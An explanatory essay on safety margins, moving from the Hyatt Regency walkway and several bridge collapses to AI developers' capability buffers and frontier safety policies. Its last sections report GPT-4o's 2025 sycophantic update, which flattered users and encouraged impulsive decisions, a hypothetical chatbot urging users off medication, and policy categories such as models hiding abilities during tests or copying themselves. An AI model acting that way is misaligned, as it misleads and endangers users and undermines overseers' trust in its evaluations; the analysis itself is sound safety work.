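On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which had been open for about a year, and killed 114 people. Investigators found no calculation showing that the failed connection was strong enough, either as the engineers first drew it or as the builders put it up. The designers of the Quebec Bridge, by contrast, had done calculations for the latticing that failed.

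### One rod, then two

Three walkways, each about 120 feet long, crossed the lobby. The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one, and the third-floor walkway hung separately to one side. Between its ends, each walkway rested on three steel cross-beams, and each cross-beam hung from the roof on two steel rods.

The cross-beams were box beams, hollow rectangular tubes made from two 8-inch-deep steel channels, each shaped like a squared-off letter C. The channels' open sides faced each other, and welds joined their tips along the middle of the beam's top and bottom. Near each end of the beam, a rod 1¼ inches thick passed through a vertical hole in both welds. The beam rested on a washer and nut on the rod.

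In the original drawings, one rod ran from the roof through the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam, with a nut under each beam. The builders used two shorter rods instead. The upper rod ended just below the fourth-floor beam. The lower rod hung from the fourth-floor beam, through another hole 4 inches further in, and held up the second-floor beam.

We can work out what this did to the upper nut by listing every force on one end of the fourth-floor beam. W is the load that one walkway puts on one end of one beam.

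- With one long rod, the fourth floor pushes the beam down with a force W, and the nut pushes it up with W. The second floor's load goes straight up the rod without touching the fourth-floor beam.
- With two rods, the fourth floor still pushes down with W, and the lower rod now pulls down with another W. Only the nut on the upper rod pushes up, so it has to supply 2W.

The change did not affect the force in the rods. In both designs, they carry W between the second and fourth floors and 2W above the fourth floor. An engineer who checked only the rods would have found the two designs equivalent.

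The National Bureau of Standards' (now NIST) *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) gives the loads. The engineers had to allow for a crowd weighing 100 pounds per square foot. One 30-foot span would then weigh about 40.6 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds), with 16.5 from the walkway and 24.1 from the people. Each box beam carried half a span on either side and shared the load between its two ends, so the load at each end, W, was about 20.3 kips. After the change, the connection at the fourth floor had to carry 40.7 kips.

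### What the connection could carry

The Bureau built and tested 60 copies of the end of a box beam and seven copies of a whole beam. It also tested a beam from the third-floor walkway, which had not fallen, then sawed it into four short pieces and tested those. In the copies of the beam's end that the Bureau observed closely, the weld between the two holes started to crack at 5 to 8 kips. As the load rose, the sides of the tube bulged. The weld then split towards the end of the beam, the lips of the channels folded back, and the nut and washer pulled through.

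The strength of each connection depended mostly on the amount of weld between the outer hole and the end of the beam. The Bureau estimated from measurements of the broken welds that the six fourth-floor connections could each carry between 18.2 and 19.3 kips, with an average of 18.6.

The investigators estimated the load at the time of the collapse by weighing seven of the eight fallen spans and studying television footage shot minutes earlier. They estimated that no more than 63 people were on the two walkways. At the most heavily loaded connection, the walkways contributed 18.9 kips and the people at most 2.5 kips, for a total of at most 21.4 kips.

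By these estimates, two of the six connections should have failed under the weight of the empty walkways, yet both had held for a year. The estimates may be slightly low, since the steel in the real beams was a little thicker than in the copies. An individual connection could also be about 2 kips stronger or weaker than its estimate. Either way, the connections had almost no strength left to carry people, and once one failed, the others could not take over its load.

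The walkways were also about 8 percent heavier than the drawings implied, partly because the builders added material to level the decks. An ordinary factor of safety would easily cover an error of that size.

Kansas City's building code followed the AISC rules, in which the lowest factor that could apply to this connection was 1.67. A connection carrying both walkways therefore needed to hold at least 1.67 × 40.7 = 68 kips. The connections as built could hold about 27 percent of that.

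The original design was inadequate too. A connection carrying one walkway should have held 1.67 × 20.3 = 33.9 kips, but the one in the drawings would have held about 20.5, or 60 percent of that. The wider third-floor walkway hung from rods that ran straight to the roof, unaltered from the original design. The code required each of its connections to carry 23.1 kips before any safety factor, but they would have failed at an estimated 20.5. With the crowd the code assumed, this walkway would probably have fallen as well.

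### If somebody had designed it for one walkway

The Bureau did not calculate what would have happened if the engineers had designed the connection properly for one walkway and the builders had then hung the second-floor walkway from it. The following arithmetic is hypothetical and uses the Bureau's figures.

A connection designed for 20.3 kips with the usual safety factor could carry 33.9 kips. The load on the night of the collapse was 21.4 kips, so this connection would have held, with a safety factor of about 1.6. The actual connection was about 10 percent weaker with two rods than with one. If the same were true of the connection designed with the usual factor, its capacity would drop to about 31 kips and its safety factor that night to about 1.4.

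| Connection | Capacity in kips | Load that night | Factor that night | Load required by the code | Factor at that load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 18.6 | 21.4 | 0.87 | 40.7 | 0.46 |
| As first drawn, with one long rod | 20.5 | 11.5 | 1.8 | 20.3 | 1.0 |
| Properly designed for one walkway, then changed | 33.9 | 21.4 | 1.6 | 40.7 | 0.83 |
| Properly designed for both walkways | 68 | 21.4 | 3.2 | 40.7 | 1.67 |

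With no safety factor, a connection designed for exactly 20.3 kips would have failed at 21.4 kips. Any factor above about 1.05 would have prevented the failure that night, or above about 1.17 after allowing for the extra hole.

The hotel would not have been safe, however. A factor of 1.67 cannot cover a doubled load, and in the third row the connection fails before the crowd reaches the size the code assumes. After carrying the walkways' own weight, the connection would have had between 12 and 15 kips of capacity left for people. That is five or six times the weight of the people there that night, but about half to three-fifths of the weight of the crowd the code assumes. The connection would have needed a factor above 2 to carry the full load after the change, and 3.3 to keep the usual margin as well.

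A factor of safety applied to the connection could have prevented the collapse, at least that evening. But raising the required factor from 1.67 to 3 would have left the connection almost exactly as weak, because no one had done the calculations for it. Heavier beams chosen for some other reason might have helped a little, through the kind of spillover that Hansson's side describes.

The arithmetic probably understates the value of doing the calculation. The box-beam connection was not a standard one that a designer could look up, and the Bureau concluded that nobody could be reasonably sure of its strength without tests or a proven method of analysis. An engineer who tried to show that it could carry 33.9 kips would have had to test it or strengthen it with steel plates to spread the load. The engineer would also have had a figure for the load, which anyone who later changed the rods could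 have compared with the new load.

### How the change got through

The structural engineering firm was G.C.E. Its president, Jack Gillum, put his professional seal on the drawings, and Daniel Duncan ran the project from day to day. Havens Steel Company made the steelwork. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Smith, 1988), the appeal judgment in the engineers' disciplinary case, gives the most detailed account of what they did.

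Engineers in Kansas City customarily left the design of many ordinary connections to the steel company. Duncan testified that he had intended Havens to design this one. Havens took the drawings to mean that G.C.E. had already designed it, and the state commission that heard the case agreed that the drawings gave that impression. Duncan's early sketches included load information, but some of it was missing from the final drawings.

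Havens then proposed the two-rod design because the single rods were causing fabrication problems. Accounts of the engineers' reply differ. Rechtien writes in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (2014) that Duncan approved the change and vouched for its soundness. Bernhardt writes in *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* (2016) that the approval was conditional, and that the engineers asked for a formal request that Havens never sent. Both accounts could be true if Duncan approved the idea but expected to examine it later.

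Another dispute was about what Duncan told one of the architects, who testified that he had asked whether the two-rod design was sound and that Duncan had said yes. The engineers' lawyers argued that the conversation might have been about how the rods would look. The appeal judges believed the architect, because there was little reason to ask a structural engineer about appearance alone.

Havens sent its unfinished shop drawings, which the workshop uses to make the parts, to an outside firm. Bernhardt reports that this firm also assumed somebody had designed the connection, because the drawing gave no loads for it and included no request to check it. The finished drawings went back to G.C.E. in early 1979. A technician there checked the sizes and materials and asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two. Duncan replied that two rods were "basically the same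 as the one rod concept".

That was true for the rods but wrong by a factor of two for the nut under the fourth-floor beam. G.C.E.'s own procedures called for a detailed check of connections like this one, but Duncan did not review it. The drawings nevertheless carried stamps showing that the contractor, the architect and the structural engineer had reviewed them.

The engineers had another chance to find the problem when part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction. Poor workmanship caused the collapse, but the owner paid G.C.E. extra to check the design of the whole lobby. Gillum promised to "personally look at every connection in the hotel". The firm reported that it had checked the suspended walkways and found them satisfactory, but Smith writes that it had checked only the steel in the roof.

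The Bureau found an entry in the architect's log for 30 October 1979 about workers refusing to go on the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment by the team inspecting the lobby's connections. The log does not include the comment. That August, an inspection firm had noted that it could not reach the hanging walkways to check their bolts.

Bernhardt partly attributes these failures to how the project was run. Construction began before the design was complete, and the first project engineer and the senior designer left early, taking their knowledge of the design with them. An earlier version had rods 1¾ inches thick, which would have met the code. The builders installed thinner rods that did not meet it, although these rods did not fail on the night of the collapse. G.C.E. also asked three times to have someone on site during construction. As in the FC Twente stadium collapse, these conditions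 help explain why nobody caught the mistake, but many hurried projects with staff changes are completed without any deaths.

### Who is responsible for a connection?

In 1984 Missouri's licensing board brought a case against Duncan, Gillum and G.C.E. After 27 days of hearings, the commission found gross negligence, and the board revoked the two men's licences and the firm's certificate. The appeal court upheld the decision in 1988. Gillum had argued that custom entitled him to rely on the steel company to design the connection. The court held that state law made the engineer who sealed the drawings responsible for the whole structure, including connections somebody else designed.

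The engineers also objected to being disciplined for the rods, which had not failed. The court replied that the lack of a failure did not matter in a licensing case. The same rule makes sense for safety margins in general, because a part that holds under a light load may still be much too weak.

The judgment settled who was legally responsible in Missouri, but a responsible engineer can still overlook a calculation. Rechtien draws a more practical lesson. Either G.C.E. or Havens could have designed the connection, and because the drawings were unclear, neither did. Drawings that show the load on every connection and identify who is to design it would address that problem. They would also help with late changes, because anyone proposing one would have to give the new load.

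After the collapse, a congressional report suggested that building codes require inspections of critical structural parts. According to Bernhardt, the International Building Code, a model code used in the United States, now does. An inspector who only compared the steel with the shop drawings would probably have passed the Hyatt walkways, because the Bureau found that the builders had followed those drawings. Someone had to calculate the load on the upper nut to find the error.

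## Does a second load path make the difference? From the Silver Bridge to the Morandi Bridge

Most suspension bridges hang from cables made of hundreds or thousands of wires, so one broken wire makes little difference. The Silver Bridge, which crossed the Ohio River between West Virginia and Ohio, hung from two chains of eyebars, which are long, flat steel bars with a hole at each end for a pin. Each link in the chains had only two eyebars, side by side. The builders had offered the chains as a cheaper alternative to wire cable.

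One eyebar broke at about 5 p.m. on 15 December 1967, and the whole suspended part of the Silver Bridge fell. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Collapse of U.S. 35 Highway Bridge*, 46 people died and 31 of the 37 vehicles on the bridge fell with it.

### A crack 3 millimetres deep

John Bennett of the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, examined the wreckage in January 1968. He considered only one fracture to be of primary importance, in an eyebar whose serial number appeared to be 330.

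In NTSB's (1970) account, the lower side of the eye, the steel ring around the pin, then snapped in a brittle fracture. The upper side had to carry the bar's entire pull, and it stretched and tore. The neighbouring bar slipped off the pin, breaking the chain. The chains had held the towers upright, so the 700-foot centre span, both side spans and the towers fell within about a minute.

The crack had started at the surface of the pin hole and was only about an eighth of an inch (3 millimetres) deep when the eye broke. It had grown over 40 years through stress corrosion and corrosion fatigue. In stress corrosion, a steady pull and a corrosive environment together crack metal that could withstand either one alone. In corrosion fatigue, the pull rises and falls, here with the traffic, and corrosion makes each cycle more damaging.

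The designers had allowed a stress of 50,000 pounds per square inch in steel that was expected to yield at 75,000 and break at 105,000. This gave safety factors of 1.5 against yielding and 2.1 against breaking, but neither applied to a cracked eye. In the invented example of a cold ship's deck, a crack had to be 32 centimetres long before it ran, because the stress was only 70 newtons per square millimetre. Stress is concentrated at the edge of a pin hole, where it may have been close to the yield stress of about 520. The critical size of a crack falls with the square of the stress, so steel as tough as that deck plate would break from a crack about 3 millimetres deep. The estimate is rough, but it shows why such a small flaw was enough.

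If twice as much steel had halved the stress, the critical depth would have been about 12 millimetres. The crack would also have grown more slowly, so a larger safety factor could have postponed the collapse, perhaps by decades. Nobody would have known the collapse was approaching, because the crack was inside the joint. The NTSB found that no inspection method of the day could have detected it without taking the joint apart, and an owner can hardly dismantle the chain of a suspension bridge that is in use.

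Among these bridges, the Silver Bridge is the best example of a collapse from a cause unknown at the time of design, because engineers in 1927 did not know that such steel could crack this way in rural air. After the collapse, the authorities closed a near twin upstream at St Marys, West Virginia, and later demolished it because they had no practical way to show that its eyebars were sound.

### Would more bars have saved it?

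Penn State's *Silver Bridge Point Pleasant Collapse* explains that the eyebars were not redundant, so the failure of one broke the continuity of the suspension system. To estimate the benefit of extra bars, suppose the designers had divided the same steel among n bars per link, all carrying the full design stress of 50,000 pounds per square inch. Losing one bar would raise the stress in the others by 50,000/(n − 1) pounds per square inch, and a sudden loss could briefly double that increase.

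| Bars in each link | Stress after a slow loss | Peak stress after a sudden loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| 3 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 67,000 | 83,000 |
| 6 | 60,000 | 70,000 |

With two bars, the peak is far above the breaking stress of 105,000, so the remaining bar might well have broken even if it had stayed on the pin. With four, the peak is above the yield stress but well below the breaking stress, so the chain would stretch a little and probably hold. The pin would also have bars on both sides of the gap, so it would be less likely to tilt and let the bars slip off.

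The sums hold only if the remaining bars are sound. All the bars were made of the same kind of steel and had hung over the same river for 40 years. A jump in stress from 50,000 to 83,000 cuts the critical crack size by almost two-thirds, so at worst a neighbouring eye with a crack just over 1 millimetre deep would break too. A chain with more bars also has more eyes in which a crack can start.

The Hercílio Luz Bridge in Florianópolis, Brazil, which opened in 1926 with four bars in each link of its chain, gives some support to the arithmetic. The authorities closed it in 1982 because of a cracked eyebar, and it was still standing when engineers began to rebuild it decades later. Supporters of redundancy would predict this, though it is weaker evidence than survival after a sudden, complete break.

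The larger advantage of four bars may be that an inspector would only have to find a broken bar, which anyone looking closely at the chain could see, rather than a 3-millimetre crack hidden inside a joint.

### Mianus: the second hanger

The Mianus River Bridge in Greenwich, Connecticut, did have a spare load path at the point where it failed. One of its spans, a 100-foot length of highway, hung by its four corners from the parts of the bridge on either side. At each corner, a pair of steel hangers connected an upper pin to a lower one.

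Rust takes up more room than the steel it replaces. At the southeast corner, it slowly pushed the hangers sideways along the pins until the inner one came off, leaving the outer hanger to carry the corner alone. According to an NTSB letter, the added weight over time started a fatigue crack near the end of the upper pin. The outer hanger worked its way outwards, and when it reached the crack, the end of the pin broke off. The span balanced briefly on its other three corners, then dropped 70 feet into the river. The collapse happened at 1:30 in the morning on 28 June 1983 and killed three people, according to NTSB's *Collapse of a Suspended Span of Interstate Route 95 Highway Bridge*.

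The second hanger worked as intended, holding up the corner long enough for a fatigue crack to grow, but nobody used that time to find the damage. The NTSB blamed deficiencies in Connecticut's inspection and maintenance programme, and noted that the law behind the national inspection standards was meant to make inspections "thorough, not cursory". Corrosion of steel was well understood in 1983, so the cause belongs with the failures that people knew how to find but did not check for closely enough.

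The bridge also shows that a structure can have redundancy at one level but not at the next. Each corner of the span had two hangers, but the span could not stay up on three corners.

### Minneapolis: thin plates in both trusses

The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis had two main steel trusses, one under each side of an eight-lane road. Flat steel sheets called gusset plates joined the members of each truss. At some joints the plates were half an inch thick, about half what they should have been. On 1 August 2007 these plates gave way and the central part of the bridge fell into the Mississippi, killing 13 people.

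NTSB's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge, Minneapolis, Minnesota, August 1, 2007* (2008) traced the thin plates to an error by the original design firm. The bridge stood for 40 years despite the error, while its owners added a thicker road surface and heavier barriers that increased the bridge's own weight by roughly a fifth. On the day it fell, contractors had also piled sand, gravel and machinery on the deck close to the weak joints. Even without these additions, a plate half as thick as it should be uses up a safety factor of about 2.

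Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the NTSB also examined corrosion, existing cracks, temperature and movement of the piers, and found that none played a part. The failure involved nothing unknown to science, but the designers had either not done the necessary calculation for the plates or done it wrongly, and later checks of the bridge's strength did not include the plates.

A second truss did not help because the road could not stay up on just one. A third truss would have reduced the load on each joint, but it would not have been a reliable fix because the same firm would probably have drawn it with the same thin plates. A good check of the calculations would have protected every joint, as the human-error view predicts.

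It is less clear whether an inspector could have helped. Before the investigation had finished, John Horsley, then head of the American association of state highway officials, told Engineering News-Record that bridge inspections could not have detected the problem. The NTSB found photographs from 1999 and 2003 that showed plates at the critical joints already bowed. Inspectors had been near those joints, but they were looking mainly for cracks and rust, and a slight bow means little to someone with no reason to doubt the plates' thickness.

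### Genoa: steel inside concrete

The Morandi Bridge in Genoa had three tall concrete towers, each with four sloping stays running from its top to support the deck. The engineer Riccardo Morandi encased the stays' steel strands in concrete to protect them from the weather. On 14 August 2018, during a rainstorm, the tower known as pier 9 and about 200 metres of the bridge collapsed, killing 43 people.

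Each tower had only four stays, so when one failed, the others could not carry its load. The deck lost its support at one corner and pulled the tower out of balance. Many later cable-stayed bridges have dozens of thinner cables, and designers check that the deck can survive the loss of any one of them. This also lets workers replace the cables one at a time.

Three experts appointed by a judge examined the remains of the stays and found a high degree of corrosion in the strands of pier 9, according to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano. Prosecutors considered an anchorage from the top of the tower's south side especially important because they believed it had come loose first. The experts described its corrosion as general and long-term, and attributed it to moisture together with sulphides and chlorides.

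The concrete failed to protect the steel and hid the damage, but people had good reason to look for it. Morandi had warned around 1980 that the local air was attacking the bridge. Raffaele Caruso, a lawyer for some of the victims' families, told reporters that the other two towers had shown the same defect and were worked on from 1993 onwards, while nobody seriously asked about the third. *Former CEO of Italian highway operator handed 12-year sentence* (The Malta Independent, 2026) reports his account and the defendants' reply that a construction defect was to blame. Both explanations could be true, because a construction defect could have let water reach the steel, but it does not explain the 25-year delay in working on the third tower. Plans to strengthen the stays of that tower, pier 9, were under way when it fell.

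Of the collapses described here, the Morandi Bridge is the clearest case of a known danger left unrepaired, and that failure was the subject of the trial. On 16 July 2026, after 287 hearings by the count of Il Sole 24 Ore's *Morandi Bridge*, the court in Genoa sentenced Giovanni Castellucci, former head of the motorway operator Autostrade per l'Italia, to 12 years in prison. Of the 57 defendants, Savonanews' *Ponte Morandi, tutti i dettagli della sentenza* (2026) counts 32 convicted, 24 acquitted on the charges connected with the collapse, and one whose case ended because of death. Those convicted included transport ministry officials and Antonino Galatà, the former head of Spea, the engineering company that worked for the operator. The two companies had already left the trial through a plea agreement worth €30 million, according to TrasportoEuropa.

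This is a first-instance verdict, so Castellucci and the others can appeal. The judges did not explain in the sentencing order which technical account they had accepted. Engineering News-Record's *Italian Court Convicts 32 in Morandi Bridge Collapse Case* reports that the judges had 90 days, until mid-October 2026, to give their written reasons, with a possible extension. A criminal court also has a narrower question to answer than an engineer does, since it can find that a manager should have ordered repairs without deciding whether the bridge should have had more stays.

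### Dresden: three girders of the same steel

The Carola Bridge in Dresden had three separate concrete girders, side by side across the Elbe. Steel tendons in the concrete squeezed it together so that it would not crack under load. In the early hours of 11 September 2024, about 100 metres of the girder that carried the trams fell into the river. No one was on it and no one was hurt.

The city asked Steffen Marx, a professor of engineering at the Technical University of Dresden, to investigate. He attributed the collapse to hydrogen-induced stress corrosion cracking, in which hydrogen released by corrosion gets into highly stressed steel and makes it brittle. The damage began during construction, around 1970, because moisture reached the tendons before workers sealed them in. Decades of traffic then added fatigue. Near the break, more than two-thirds of the tendons in the top slab were badly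 damaged.

Engineers already knew about this kind of cracking, which had contributed to the partial collapse of Berlin's Congress Hall in 1980. In Dresden, however, the tendons were buried in the girder, and Marx concluded that ordinary inspections could not have predicted the failure.

Redundancy in Dresden helped among the girders but not among the tendons. A girder with many tendons can lose a few without much trouble, but here one cause had damaged most of the tendons at the critical place. The other two girders stayed up when their neighbour fell, although cross-beams connected them. However, they had the same kind of steel and the same defect as the girder that fell, much like the hangers from one bad batch. Early in 2025 microphones picked up more wires breaking, and the city had the rest of the bridge demolished.

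### Bridges that lost a main member and stood

On 13 December 2000, part of the Hoan Bridge in Milwaukee sagged by several feet after two of the three steel girders supporting the span fractured. The cracks had started where a horizontal plate met a vertical stiffener and the girder's web. The steel at that point could not stretch in any direction, so it broke without a fatigue crack to give warning. The load moved through the concrete deck and cross-bracing to the third girder, and to the neighbouring spans because the girders ran continuously over the piers. Nobody died. The authorities closed the bridge and later blew up the damaged span.

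The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi at Memphis. Its main spans are arches, and each arch has horizontal ties that stop its ends from spreading apart. On 11 May 2021 an inspector saw that one tie, a hollow steel box, had cracked through about half of its cross-section. The rest of the box was carrying the tension, perhaps together with the floor of the bridge. The authorities closed the bridge that day and repaired it over the summer.

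A photograph taken from the river then showed that the crack had been there since at least 2016, and it also appeared in a drone video from 2019. The bridge had therefore carried motorway traffic with a cracked tie for about five years, through repeated inspections. The Arkansas transport department dismissed the employee who had missed the crack.

In 1977, the captain of a passing towboat noticed that a steel girder on the Interstate 79 bridge at Neville Island, near Pittsburgh, had broken all the way through. The bridge stayed up because its deck and bracing carried enough of the load to the other girder and to the intact parts of the broken one on either side of the break. An engineer counting load paths would have expected it to fall, since it had only two main girders.

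These bridges support Hansson's side of the dispute about margins as well as the fourth view, because nobody had designed the decks and bracing to carry this load. They also had some luck, since the traffic was probably much lighter than the design load, and a span that holds on an ordinary day might not hold when it is full of lorries. A few cases of survival also don't show how often bridges survive.

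| Bridge | Deaths | What failed | State of knowledge | What happened to the load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver, 1967 | 46 | One of two eyebars | Unknown for this steel and setting | No other path |
| Mianus, 1983 | 3 | Hangers and a pin | Known, but nobody checked properly | Second hanger held for a time |
| I-35W, 2007 | 13 | Gusset plates | Known, but left out or miscalculated | Neither truss could hold the road alone |
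| Morandi, 2018 | 43 | Probably a stay | Known and not repaired | No other stay could take over |
| Carola, 2024 | 0 | Most tendons at one place | Mechanism known, damage hidden | One girder fell, two stood |
| Hoan, 2000 | 0 | Two of three girders | Poorly understood detail | Third girder, deck and next spans |
| Hernando de Soto, 2021 | 0 | Half of a tie | Visible, but missed for years | Rest of the tie |

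### What the spare time is worth

If a bridge can stand for several years with a broken member, the value of that time depends on how likely inspectors are to notice the break. If they come every two years and have a 90 percent chance of finding a broken bar on each visit, the chance of missing it on two visits is 1 percent. Inspectors had practically no chance of finding a crack hidden inside the Silver Bridge's joint, so more ordinary inspections could not have made up for the lack of additional bars.

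The 1 percent figure holds only if the visits are independent. At Memphis they were not, because the same inspector missed the crack more than once, and someone who overlooks a crack one year is likely to overlook it the next. Sending a different inspector on every second visit would cost little and might do more good than doubling the number of visits.

Inspection can also work without redundancy if the damage is visible and slow. Even with only one hanger at each corner of the Mianus span, someone who looked closely enough could have seen the hangers moving along the pins. At Genoa, inspecting pier 9's strands and repairing them promptly would have made the lack of extra stays much less important. But this depends on people finding the right damage and acting on it, and at Genoa they had 25 years to do so. A second load path helps even when they do neither, at least for a while. The Minneapolis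 bridge first needed a calculation, and neither a second load path nor a careful search for cracks was a good substitute.

### The American rules

The collapse of the Silver Bridge led the United States to inspect its bridges systematically. Congress called for national standards in 1968, and from 1971 the rules generally required an inspection at least every two years. At first the rules applied only to bridges on federally aided highways. The NTSB had pointed out that most of the country's older bridges were on other roads and asked the government to look for ways to cover them. Congress extended the standards to the remaining public highway bridges in 1978.

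In the same year, the state highway officials' association issued a plan for fracture-critical members, the steel parts in tension whose fracture would probably bring down all or part of a bridge. The plan required tougher steel and stricter welding control for these members. After the Mianus collapse, the federal government added a requirement that inspectors examine each one from within arm's reach. Both eyebars in every link of the Silver Bridge would have counted as fracture-critical, but an arm's-length inspection would not have found the crack.

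Engineers usually identified these members by counting girders. A bridge with two main girders was classed as fracture-critical, and a bridge with three or more normally was not. This method is quick, but it can underestimate a bridge's redundancy, as it did at Neville Island. It can also overestimate redundancy, as at the Hoan Bridge, where two of the three girders broke at almost the same time.

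In 2022 the Federal Highway Administration replaced the term with "nonredundant steel tension member". The new definition recognises three ways in which a member can be redundant:

- The bridge has enough other main members to carry the load, as in a chain with many bars.
- The structure as a whole can carry it, for instance through the deck and bracing. Engineers show this with a detailed computer model in which they cut the member.
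- The member itself consists of several pieces bolted or riveted together, so that a crack in one piece does not run into the next. Riveted seams once stopped cracks in ships for the same reason.

An owner who can demonstrate redundancy by an approved method may leave the member out of the arm's-length inspections. Engineers following the guide for the computer model check the damaged bridge at the moment of fracture, with an allowance for the jolt, and then check whether it could keep carrying traffic until somebody finds the break. The second check makes sense only if ordinary inspections continue.

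This improves on counting girders and lets owners spend their inspection budgets on the bridges that need them most. But like any removal check, the computer model can make a bridge look safer than it is if the members share a defect or the drawings are wrong.

The category also covers only steel members in tension, so it excludes a concrete girder like Dresden's, no matter how many of its tendons have cracked. The gusset plates in Minneapolis needed a different remedy. After that collapse, the NTSB asked for load calculations that include gusset plates whenever owners plan to modify a steel truss bridge that has no second load path. Engineering News-Record's *NTSB Cites Gussets and Loads in Collapse* reports that the NTSB also wanted a quality-control programme for bridge design and load ratings for new bridges. If the owner of the I-35W bridge had done the gusset-plate calculations before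 thickening the deck in the 1970s, it would probably have discovered that the plates were too thin even for the existing deck.

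## Do capability buffers for AI models cover harms that nobody listed?

After the Minneapolis collapse, bridge owners could add gusset plates to their load calculations because engineers already knew how such plates fail. Companies that build AI models have far less experience to help them list what could go wrong. The leading ones, including Google, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), publish policies for the most serious dangers. These policies rely on a capability buffer, a margin much like a factor of safety, between a model's measured ability and the level at which the policy requires stronger safeguards.

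### How a buffer works

A developer sets up a buffer in four steps:

1. It lists harm pathways, the sequences of events that could lead from a model to actual harm. For example, someone with little training might use a model to make a biological weapon.
2. For each pathway, it works out the least ability a model would need and makes that the capability threshold.
3. It tests its models for that ability.
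4. It sets an alarm some distance below the threshold. When a model reaches the alarm, staff investigate and prepare stronger safeguards.

The gap between the alarm and the threshold allows for tests that underestimate the model and for progress before the next test. In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute (the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and it set the buffer at a factor of six. A model just below the alarm at one test could therefore reach at most two-thirds of the dangerous amount by the next. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the policy by the research organisation GovAI, the company also committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

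OpenAI used a margin of this kind in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its policy. Partly for this reason, it stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). Hacking was on OpenAI's list, so there was a threshold to apply the margin to.

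### What the margins are attached to

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way of complying with European AI law. Under Measure 4.1 of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers decide whether a model is acceptable by applying criteria, with a safety margin, to "each identified systemic risk". The margin has to allow for tests that miss some of a model's ability, for later improvements, and for safeguards that fail. Each of these allowances corrects the estimate of a danger that is already in the analysis, as do the terms in the derivation of the American steel factors.

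Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) derives its thresholds from "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. It deems a model that reaches none of its levels acceptable for development and release, because such a model should lack the abilities that the severe scenarios require. This follows only if the list of scenarios is complete. Google reviews its list, and the latest version of the framework added lower levels for significant but less extreme risks. If a model sets off an alarm but staff judge it still far from the threshold, they may also move the alarm. That can be a sensible correction, but it also shrinks the margin between the alarm and the threshold.

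Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can identify a causal pathway to severe harm and measure the ability involved. It also aims to address "all plausible known vectors" of harm. These rules are reasonable for deciding what to test, since nobody can write a test for a danger they cannot describe, but they exclude unknown dangers by design. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a section headed "Unknown unknowns", in which OpenAI called its list of categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for new ones. The 2025 version has no such section and instead lists five research categories, such as a model's ability to copy itself or to hide its ability during tests.

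| Policy | Dangers listed |
|---|---|
| European code | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and any others the developer identifies |
| Google, 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Two grades of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research |

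A second OpenAI policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the same four fixed categories as the European code and calls for "appropriate safety margins" when staff decide whether a risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a partial exception to the focus on ability. One of its four thresholds concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for subterfuge. Anthropic examines what these systems are inclined to do as well as what they can do. The company has also replaced its fixed safety levels with a call for strong arguments that a model is safe, and it has promised to publish its criteria for choosing which dangers to assess, so outsiders can at least question the list. But a tendency still counts only if it leads to a harm that Anthropic has named, in this case sabotage that raises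 the odds of a later global catastrophe.

All these policies deal with extreme harms. OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The companies handle lesser harms under other rules, so not every unlisted harm should count as a failure of these policies.

### A model far below the threshold

A hypothetical company scores its models from 0 to 100 on how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. It sets the threshold at 60 and the alarm at 45, and its chatbot scores 20. Its engineers then retrain the chatbot using customers' ratings, and it becomes more inclined to agree with whatever people say.

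Each week, 10,000 users tell the chatbot that they want to stop taking a prescribed medicine without seeing a doctor. The old version encouraged 1 percent of them, and the new one encourages 10 percent.

| Version | Biology score | Alarm at 45 | Alarm at 30 | Users encouraged to stop each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 20 | Passes | Passes | 100 |
| After retraining | 20 | Passes | Passes | 1,000 |

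Moving the alarm from 45 to 30 doubles the buffer but makes no difference to these users, because a margin against one kind of failure does not protect against another. An alarm at 15 would have prevented the harm, but only by keeping both versions off the market.

The company could fix the problem by measuring how often the chatbot endorses dangerous decisions and setting a limit. This would need no scientific advance, but somebody would have to think of it before the release.

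### Harms that the tests had not looked for

Something similar happened at OpenAI on 25 April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the update had done well on its standard tests and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but managers gave more weight to the favourable numbers. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured it. The company thought one likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the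 signal that kept sycophancy in check.

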